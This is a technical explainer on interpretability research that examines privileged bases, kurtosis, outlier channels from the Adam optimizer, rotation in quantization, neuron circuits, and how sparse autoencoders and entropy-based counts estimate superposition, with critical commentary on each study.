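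Without special axes, we would expect a kurtosis of 3. Each feature would point in a random direction, and the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like independent Gaussian samples. Adding several features gives another Gaussian. A kurtosis clearly above 3 therefore indicates a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features aligned with the axes would also produce it if their strengths were Gaussian.

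Kurtosis is closely related to per-token entropy. If the coordinates average zero, and $p_i$ is each coordinate's share of the squared activity, then

$$K(a) = d\sum_i p_i^2, \qquad H_{\text{token}}(a) \ge \log_2\frac{d}{K(a)}$$

If a vector has 1,280 coordinates and a kurtosis of 3, its per-token entropy is at least 8.7 bits. The maximum is 10.3 bits. A Gaussian vector has about 9.3 bits, and a vector with one nonzero coordinate has 0. A few outlier coordinates can therefore give the residual stream a low per-token entropy.

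In the trained model, kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations, kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. They then trained variants of the model to find which part of the system favoured the original axes.

| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis where the MLP layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
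| LayerNorm replaced with a rotation-invariant version of RMSNorm | Far above 3, possibly higher than in the ordinary model | Far above 3 |
| One fixed random rotation between the stream and all layers | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| A different fixed rotation at every read and write | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

All the variants performed about as well as the ordinary model. The second row rules out LayerNorm as the cause of the outliers. Rotating the weights of the trained RMSNorm model barely changed its loss, and the model with a different basis for every layer trained just as well. Both results count against the hypothesis that floating-point rounding favours keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. The last two rows suggest that the outliers come from the computation inside the layers, and that they become large only when the layers share a basis.

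The remaining suspect was Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. It adjusts each weight by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

where $m_i$ is a running average of that weight's gradient, $v_i$ is a running average of its square, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The division is done weight by weight, so it depends on the axes. For example, if the first gradient is (1, 0.1), Adam changes both weights by the same amount. If we store the same two weights in axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.78, −0.64), and Adam again changes both stored weights by equal amounts. Translated back, this step changes only the first original weight. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in either basis.

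Elhage and colleagues attributed the privileged basis to Adam only provisionally, because they had ruled out the alternatives but hadn't tested a different optimizer. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) don't have a privileged basis in the residual stream. It also reproduces the outlier channels in a model of only 12 million parameters trained on children's stories. SGD often trains transformers more slowly than Adam, so the comparison would be most convincing between models with the same loss. Still, the two sets of experiments together are good evidence that Adam is the cause.

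An optimizer can concentrate activity in a few coordinates without giving each concept its own coordinate. If we measured low per-token entropy in the residual stream of an ordinary model, we would have to check how much of it came from outlier coordinates before treating it as evidence of separated concepts.

### What rotation does to the outliers

*QuaRot* rotates the residual stream with a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. In LLaMA-2-7B, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates. If only one of them were nonzero, with a value of 64, the rotation would make every coordinate 1 or −1. The per-token entropy would rise from 0 to its maximum of 12 bits, without changing the model's output. In the model's tenth layer, the activations entering the MLP had clear outliers before the rotation and none after it.

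The effect matters in practice because of how 4-bit storage rounds activations. *QuaRot* sets the rounding step for each token to one seventh of its largest absolute value. If the largest value is 70, the step is 10 and any activation between -5 and 5 becomes zero. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for LLaMA-2-7B.

| Method | Outlier channels kept at higher precision | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
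| Original 16-bit model | – | 5.47 |
| *QuaRot*, 4 bits | 0 | 6.10 |
| QUIK, 4 bits, no rotation | 256 | 8.87 |
| OmniQuant, 4 bits, no rotation | 0 | 14.26 |
| SmoothQuant, 4 bits, no rotation | 0 | 83.12 |

The methods also differ in other ways, including how some of them round the weights, so rotation doesn't explain the whole gap. But the model doesn't need its outliers to be in single coordinates.

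The choice of rotation matters for rounding too. With 4-bit activations, Hadamard matrices work much better than random rotations. *DFRot* (2024) traces the difference to rare tokens with massive activations. In its experiments, the gap disappeared when those tokens were kept at 16 bits. This makes sense if a few coordinates dominate such a token. A Hadamard matrix spreads a single outlier evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, while a random rotation typically leaves the largest coordinate at almost four times the root-mean-square size.

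### Sparse circuits in MLP neurons

The strongest evidence for the neuron basis comes from MLP activations, the values just after the nonlinearity. Arora and colleagues compared them with MLP outputs, the vectors that the layer adds to the residual stream, in Llama 3.1 8B. They used unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured $m$, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. For each way of dividing up the model, they ranked the units by their estimated effect on $m$. They kept the highest-ranked units as a circuit $C$ and fixed all the others at their average values. They then calculated how much of the full model's preference the circuit preserved:

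$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every unit at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1.

Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because only the activations have a privileged basis. But the output matrix also compresses 14,336 neurons into 4,096 coordinates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation. We could isolate it by rotating the MLP activations after the nonlinearity, undoing the rotation in the output matrix, and searching for circuits again.

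The finding that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse-autoencoder features depends on how one estimates each unit's effect. With integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between two inputs, autoencoder features gave somewhat smaller circuits. RelP, which replaces each nonlinearity with a linear approximation for the given input and needs only one backward pass, eliminated this difference. With RelP, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference. Similarly, in two Gemma 2 models, neurons were competitive with autoencoder features and far sparser than MLP outputs.

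They also did the reverse test, fixing only the circuit's neurons at their averages. This removed nearly all of the preference, so the remaining MLP neurons could do little of the task without the circuit. This kind of test helps judge displacement because it would reveal a second copy of the information spread over many other neurons. Here it covers only one grammatical property.

Some neurons in the agreement circuit seem to mix concepts. One is negative on plural subjects in English and positive, less cleanly, on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "to be able to". Another is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. We might call either neuron a broad "plural" detector or say that it has several features, and a test on English agreement can't show which description is right.

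Arora and colleagues found more recognizable steps in how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From the 257 neurons their method selected for this question, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top prediction. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

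This is good causal evidence that some neurons have identifiable roles. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, so we can't infer how readable the other 234 are. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Several concepts within one neuron

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for separate concepts within a single neuron's weights. Their method, ROTATE, multiplies a neuron's weight vector $w$ by the model's final prediction matrix $U$, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. They then compute the kurtosis of those scores, which is high if the neuron is strongly connected to a few tokens and barely connected to the rest.

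There is some evidence that this kurtosis tracks specialization. Earlier researchers had identified neurons that strongly promote a single concept. Their median kurtosis was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

ROTATE searches for a rotation $R$ that turns $w$ into a vector $v = Rw$ with high kurtosis, while staying close to $w$. It minimizes

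$$-\lambda\log\big(1 + K(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

The result is called a vocabulary channel. The method then masks the tokens that stand out most in this channel and repeats the search, for a total of 50 rounds per weight vector.

The tests on AlexNet and the residual stream applied one rotation to a whole layer, which kept all the layer's information. ROTATE finds a different rotation for each channel and applies it to one neuron's weight vector $w$. A rotation can turn $w$ into any other vector of the same length, so ROTATE is effectively a search for nearby vectors with high kurtosis. A single channel doesn't preserve what the neuron does, so tests of the neuron's behaviour have to show whether the channel is useful.

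Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each channel, then wrote texts that matched the description and texts that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the matching texts. In another test, they gave a language model an input that strongly activated the neuron and asked it to pick the relevant channel's description from five options.

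| Method (range over four layers) | Channels or features that passed | Correct description picked |
|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 46–71% | 49–60% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, existing descriptions | 33–45% | 41–49% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, described in the same way as the channels | 34–49% | 36–42% |
| Random baseline | 17–25% | 20% |

ROTATE had the best result in every layer, and it found its channels without using any activations. The autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they were trained to reconstruct residual-stream activations, not to decompose neuron weights. FastICA, a standard algorithm for independent component analysis, did no better than chance when applied to the weights. However, more than half of ROTATE's channels in the two Gemma layers failed the first test.

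Removing a channel from a neuron's input weights reduced the neuron's activation to nearly zero on inputs assigned to that channel, but barely changed it on other inputs. Part of this contrast follows from the method, which assigns each input to the channel it matches most closely. The test on output weights doesn't have this problem. Removing a channel from those weights made its tokens 87–90% less frequent in text decoded from the neuron's weights. Removing a different channel from the same neuron made those tokens 14–24% more frequent on average, although this varied widely.

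The channels also helped describe what neurons do when they are less active. On inputs ranked 100th to 500th by activation, a language-model judge preferred descriptions based on ROTATE in 63–69% of comparisons with an established method that relies on the strongest activations. On the strongest activations, ROTATE nearly tied with another method, which combines top examples with the neuron's vocabulary scores. This fits the concern about the SoLU ratings that a neuron's strongest examples can give an incomplete picture of it.

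These results suggest that many ordinary MLP neurons mix several concepts, even though their axes are privileged. They don't show how many concepts each neuron mixes, because the researchers fixed the number of searches at 50, and one broad concept such as "cities" could be split into channels for different regions. The method is also biased towards concepts with characteristic words. A concept such as "near the end of a paragraph" might not produce a high-kurtosis channel.

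They also don't show whether the concepts are in superposition. For that, we need the direction of each feature across the whole layer.

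## Measuring entropy on learned features instead of neurons

A sparse autoencoder is meant to learn the direction of each feature from a layer's activations. Entropy computed on its feature activations depends on how well the autoencoder learned those features, not on the neuron axes.

### What a sparse autoencoder minimizes

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $N$ entries into a longer code $z$ with $D$ entries, then rebuilds $x$ from the code:

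$$z = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b), \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}z = \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The columns $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary of directions, and $z_i$ is how strongly the vector uses direction $i$. Training minimizes the average over tokens of

$$\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the code, which makes most entries zero on any one token. The sparsity weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Because $D$ is larger than $N$, the dictionary can have a separate entry for each of several overlapping directions, such as the three spokes in a plane.

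Now suppose we rotate every activation vector, replacing $x$ with $Rx$. If we also replace $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $W_{\text{enc}}R^\top$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $RW_{\text{dec}}$, then

$$\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}R^\top Rx + b) = z, \qquad \lVert Rx - RW_{\text{dec}}z\rVert = \lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The code, the error and the penalty stay the same, so every autoencoder for the original activations has an equally good counterpart for the rotated ones, and any entropy computed from the codes is the same for both. Training might not find that counterpart, because the updates of an optimizer such as Adam depend on the choice of axes.

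Rotation can no longer hide overlap from the measure, but rescaling still can. If we multiply all activations by $\alpha$ and let the codes scale with them, the loss becomes

$$\alpha^2\left(\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\lVert z\rVert_1\right)$$

Shrinking a layer's activations tenfold has the same effect as making the sparsity weight ten times as large. The sparsity penalty can also remove weak features. If a dictionary direction has length 1 and its feature occurs alone with strength $s$, the best code entry is $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this entry is zero for any such feature weaker than 0.05. Both the dictionary and the neuron entropy could therefore miss features that a network keeps in a tail of small activations.

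### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues use the codes to estimate how many features a layer carries. They add up each entry's activity over all tokens and divide by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j\sum_s |z_{j,s}|}$$

where $s$ runs over the tokens. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, with natural logarithms:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

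If $k$ entries have equal shares and the rest have none, $F$ is $k$. Their measure of superposition is $F/N$, the number of effective features per neuron.

Suppose a dictionary has one entry for each of the three spokes, and their total activities are 80, 10 and 10. The entropy is $0.8 \times 0.22 + 2 \times 0.1 \times 2.30 = 0.64$, so $F = e^{0.64} = 1.89$. The layer has two neurons, so the ratio is 0.95. The table compares this with other layers of two neurons, assuming the dictionary has found the true features.

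| Features in two neurons | Shares of activity | $F$ | $F/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles | 50%, 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Two at right angles | 90%, 10% | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| Three at 120° | 33% each | 3 | 1.5 |
| Three at 120° | 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.89 | 0.95 |

$F$ is better understood as a count of features weighted by use, because the shares contain no information about angles. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so that a ratio above 1 means superposition. The last row shows that this interpretation is too strong, since the ratio is below 1 even though three directions in a plane interfere no matter how rarely the network uses two of them.

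They tried the eigenvalues of the activations first, but these can't indicate more features than there are neurons. They also prefer measuring activity to measuring weights, because a dictionary can contain entries that never fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives another example of how weights can mislead. It scores how much of a dimension feature $i$ has to itself by $\lVert W_i\rVert^2/\sum_j(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$, and a feature with weights of only a millionth can still score 1. Scaling $W_i$ to length 1 in the denominator would fix this example.

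### Tests on networks with known features

To check the method, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues designed. Each network stored 20 features in five neurons, and how often each feature was absent varied across networks from 0.1% to 99.9% of the time. They calculated a reference value for superposition from each network's weights, where the feature directions are visible. They then trained autoencoders with 40-entry codes on the activations alone and estimated superposition from those codes. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. An alternative estimate based on the autoencoder's squared weights gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 where the researchers expected 1 to 4.

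This correlation is good evidence that the measure can rank networks by superposition. It is weaker evidence that the counts are accurate, because the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were double the true value. The networks also covered nearly the whole range of sparsity, and differences between more similar networks would be harder to detect.

A second experiment supports the absolute scale in one setting. Tracr is a program that compiles simple algorithms into transformer weights. A compiled model for reversing sequences used 45 dimensions in the residual stream, but the autoencoder found only about 12 effective features. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the stream, $F/N$ rose to about 1 and stopped there. Further compression reduced the number of effective features, and the model eventually failed. A compiled model for sorting, with about 10 features, behaved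 the same way. The researchers suggest that these tasks resist superposition because their features are active on most inputs, so interference would do too much damage.

### Dictionary size and sparsity weight

With a learned dictionary, the count depends on how finely the dictionary divides the concepts. Suppose four entries have equal shares, so $F = 4$. A larger dictionary might split each entry in two, for example replacing "dog" with "large dog" and "small dog", which is called feature splitting. If the new entries also have equal shares, $F$ doubles to 8 although the network hasn't changed.

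Bereska and colleagues tested for it using a network with 64 hidden neurons. Each input contained 12 bits in three groups of four, plus a signal that selected one group, and the network had to decide whether that group contained an odd number of ones. They varied the dictionary's size from half to 16 times the width of the hidden layer.

| Sparsity weight $\lambda$ | What happened as the dictionary grew |
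|---|---|
| 0.01 | The count kept growing |
| 0.1 or more | The count levelled off |
| 10 | The penalty suppressed the features entirely |

They take the plateau as a sign that the measure captures the network's own structure, but it shows only that the count is stable. A strong penalty could also produce a plateau if it suppressed weak features before a larger dictionary could represent them. A weight of 0.1 isn't a general threshold, since its effect depends on the scale of the activations.

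They recommend comparing networks only under identical autoencoder settings. If a training penalty has shrunk one network's activations, identical settings aren't enough, because the same sparsity weight $\lambda$ then acts as a stronger penalty on that network. Rescaling both sets of activations to the same average size first would remove this difference. Repeating the comparison at several dictionary sizes and values of $\lambda$ would also help, since a difference that reverses between settings is weak evidence about the networks.

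### Why dropout can lower the count

Dropout sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one neuron. On the same task, it reduced the number of effective features by up to 50%, and higher dropout rates gave lower counts. This seems to conflict with earlier work by Marshall and Kirchner (2024), who argue in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* that dropout encourages polysemantic neurons. If each dropout layer erases half of the neurons, a code without redundancy keeps only an eighth of its information after three layers. A code that spreads each feature over many neurons can recover from such losses.

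The two results are compatible because a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer of four neurons represents four features, one per neuron. Then $F$ is 4 if the features are equally active, and losing a neuron means losing a feature. If the layer instead represents only the two features

$$(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5,\ -0.5)$$

each feature survives the loss of any one neuron, though with less strength. Every neuron now responds to both features, but the features are at right angles and $F$ has fallen to 2. Bereska and colleagues give this kind of explanation: redundant copies use up capacity, so the network drops its less essential features. In their experiments dropout had less effect on wider networks, which fits, because wider networks have more room for copies.

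*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) provides independent evidence for the redundancy. It measured redundancy directly in networks trained on logic tasks and found that dropout increased it in the hidden layers. The effect of dropout on single neurons is less clear. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) trained networks to recognize ten classes, with 220 to 310 runs at each dropout rate. The average number of neurons that responded to only one class generally increased with dropout. The paper points out that when 20% of neurons drop out, a fully distributed code always loses some information, while a code that uses a single neuron is unaffected 80% of the time. Using several neurons for the same class further reduces the risk of losing the information.

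Dropout also reduced accuracy in Bereska and colleagues' experiment, so the networks may have had fewer features partly because they had learned less of the task. $F$ can also fall as performance improves. When the researchers trained a small network to add numbers modulo 53, $F$ dropped sharply just as the network began to solve examples it hadn't seen. Neither drop shows that the remaining features overlap less.

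### Two counts for one layer of Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues also applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using existing autoencoders with 32,768 entries per layer. The number of effective features rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. MLP outputs had the most and attention outputs the fewest.

The paper gives two different numbers for MLP layer 1, where the count peaks. The text reports 5,600 effective features out of 21,000 active dictionary entries, but the corresponding figure's caption gives 10,000 and describes this as 20 times the number of neurons. The autoencoder's input has 512 coordinates, so 10,000 features would be 19.5 per coordinate and 5,600 would be 10.9. The text also gives a ratio of 20 elsewhere, which agrees with the caption. The paper doesn't explain the 5,600, so we can't tell whether it is a mistake or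 comes from a different measurement.

The ratio is far above 1 either way. However, the 512 coordinates belong to the vector that the layer writes to the residual stream, not to the layer's 2,048 neurons. The result therefore suggests heavy superposition in the layer's output, where the neuron basis isn't privileged, but doesn't measure overlap among the MLP neurons. The researchers checked that the count settles after about 20,000 text samples, but more text can't correct for feature splitting. A different dictionary could give quite a different count.

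### A binary code with an entropy penalty

Bereska and colleagues compute an entropy after training the autoencoder. Cho and colleagues instead make entropy part of the autoencoder's loss. Their Binary Autoencoder turns a hidden state with $d$ entries into a code of $4d$ units, each of which is either 0 or 1:

$$h_B = \Gamma(h_0W_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h_0 = h_BW_{\text{out}} + b$$

The step function $\Gamma$ gives 1 for inputs of zero or more and 0 otherwise. It has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth sigmoid instead. As with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, rotating the hidden states and the weight matrices together leaves the code unchanged.

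The loss adds two penalties to the reconstruction error, both computed over a batch of 512 hidden states:

$$\alpha_e\,H(\bar h_B) + \alpha_c\sum_{i\neq j}\left|\operatorname{Cov}(h_{B,i},\ h_{B,j})\right|$$

Here $\bar h_B$ is the fraction of the batch on which each unit fires, and $H$ is the sum of the units' marginal entropies. The covariance term is meant to bring that sum closer to the joint entropy. Suppose two units always fire together, on half of the inputs. Their marginal entropies add up to 2 bits, but their joint entropy is only 1 bit. Their covariance is 0.25, so the covariance term pushes the autoencoder to stop using one of them or give it a different role.

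The paper's test on artificial data is harder to interpret because the printed formula for $H$ leaves out the term for units that don't fire. Cho and colleagues chose $r$ perpendicular directions in 2,048 dimensions and built each vector by including each direction at random with probability 1/2, so the data has $r$ bits of entropy. For values of $r$ up to 512, the autoencoder's estimate was close to $r$. With one unit per direction, the printed formula would give only $r/2$, because each unit would contribute half a bit. The code most likely used the full formula, although two opposite units per direction would also make the printed formula give $r$.

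With both penalties turned off, the estimates were higher but still fairly close to $r$. In a run with $r = 2$, the entropy fell sharply during training even without the penalties. We therefore need a second run without a penalty before we can attribute a fall in entropy to it. The test used perpendicular directions, and never more directions than dimensions, so it doesn't show that the method can separate features in superposition.

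Cho and colleagues then compared the features this autoencoder found in Llama 3.2 models with those from other autoencoders. For each feature, a language model looked at tokens on which the feature was prominent and described what they had in common. It then judged whether other such tokens fitted the description, and the feature's score was the share that did. The table compares this autoencoder with a top-$k$ autoencoder, which keeps only the largest code entries on each token. It gives the number of features with a score above zero and the mean score, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

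| Model and layer | Binary: features | Binary: mean score | Top-$k$: features | Top-$k$: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 5 | 2,449 | 0.44 | 2,763 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 9 | 3,624 | 0.39 | 2,542 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 11 | 4,140 | 0.38 | 2,684 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 14 | 3,971 | 0.32 | 2,004 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 20 | 6,805 | 0.35 | 2,508 | 0.43 |

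The Binary Autoencoder found the most features of any method tested in four of the five layers, but the top-$k$ autoencoder had a higher mean score in all five. The feature count is also generous because it includes any feature with a score above zero, which requires only one matching token. Cho and colleagues reply that their method finds additional features that are hard to describe in words. When they kept only its 3,500 best features in layer 11, the mean score rose to 0.57. But they didn't remove the worst features of the other autoencoders, which would have raised those scores too.

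The binary code also affects the number of features counted. A property with many possible strengths, such as a colour value, needs several on/off units. When Cho and colleagues let groups of four units encode one number, the count of active features in layer 11 fell from 5,464 to 2,841. The hidden states were the same, so the larger count partly reflects the restriction to single bits.

A unit with low entropy isn't necessarily rarely active, either. Under the full formula, a unit that fires on 90% of inputs has the same entropy as one that fires on 10%, and under the printed formula the 90% unit has lower entropy. When Cho and colleagues interpret the features, they account for this by measuring how far a unit departs from its usual value, so a unit that is nearly always on counts as prominent when it switches off.

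They also used the method to track information in the 1B model. Entropy was higher in deeper layers, and fell at the last token of a sentiment question when the prompt contained more worked examples. They suggest that the examples help the model remove information irrelevant to the task. If so, the lower entropy reflects the removal of information, and we can't infer from it whether the remaining concepts are better separated.

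### Features that a dictionary misses

All of these measures assume that the dictionary contains the network's real features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that this generally holds only when the features are extremely sparse. They analyse a simplified autoencoder whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. They prove that the true feature directions are an optimal dictionary for this autoencoder if overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, although the codes can be wrong even with the right directions.

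Take three features along the three spokes, present with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Projecting the activation vector onto each direction gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.7\\0.5\\0.3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0\\-0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

and the ReLU turns this into (0.3, 0, 0). Two of the three features have vanished. If we computed effective features from this one token, we would get 1 instead of 2.84.

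A better autoencoder couldn't fully solve this. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation vector. The vector alone doesn't show which combination is present, although the surrounding tokens might. Extreme sparsity helps because, when only one feature is present at a time, the projections onto the other two are negative and the ReLU removes them, so the code is exact.

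Cui and colleagues conclude that full separation is mathematically impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. Their proofs don't quite establish this for the autoencoders that researchers use, because they leave out the L1 penalty and the encoder bias, which both affect which entries fire. In their experiments on artificial data, autoencoder entries responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser, which supports the general link between sparsity and separation.

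They also propose weighting some coordinates of the activation vector more heavily in the reconstruction error, such as those with higher variance. In Pythia-160M, this kind of weighting raised an automatic interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average. But unequal weights make the loss depend on the axes again, so entropies computed from such a dictionary would no longer be invariant under rotation.

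Low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains the network's features. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from known features and tested four autoencoder designs. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On activations from real models, they also tested autoencoders whose directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and were about as good at editing the model's behaviour. An effective-feature count from such a dictionary could look reasonable even if the dictionary captured few of the features the network uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly concludes that autoencoders can perform well without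 reproducing the same features.

Autoencoders sometimes succeed on artificial data, though. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a range of sparsity weights over which autoencoders recovered the true directions almost perfectly, provided the dictionary was large enough. With a language model, however, we don't know the true directions, so we can't check whether a given weight is in that range.

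### Interpretable features in random transformers

In their main experiment, Heap and colleagues tested whether interpretable dictionary entries show that a model has learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained word embeddings. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

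A language model described 100 entries from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in new text activated the entry. In the larger models, trained and random transformers had similar scores, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random transformers was wider in the smallest models.

Superposition in the text could explain this. If an input vector is $Dz$, where $z$ contains sparse features and $D$ their directions, a random weight matrix $W$ turns it into $WDz$, which has the same sparse features in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLP layers can make activations look sparser than their inputs, but they don't establish which effect matters more.

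One entropy measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each dictionary entry's activity was spread over different tokens, which is a context entropy with tokens as the categories. In trained models this entropy rose in later layers, where entries tended to respond to ideas that many words can express. In random models it usually stayed lower, because entries responded to one or a few particular tokens. A low value can therefore mean that an entry has a simple, consistent trigger that can arise without training.

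Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores can't show whether autoencoders capture what trained models have learned. The same concern applies to the effective feature count $F$. Some of the count in a trained model may come from structure that random weights would also pass along, so it would help to measure $F$ in a randomized copy of the model too.
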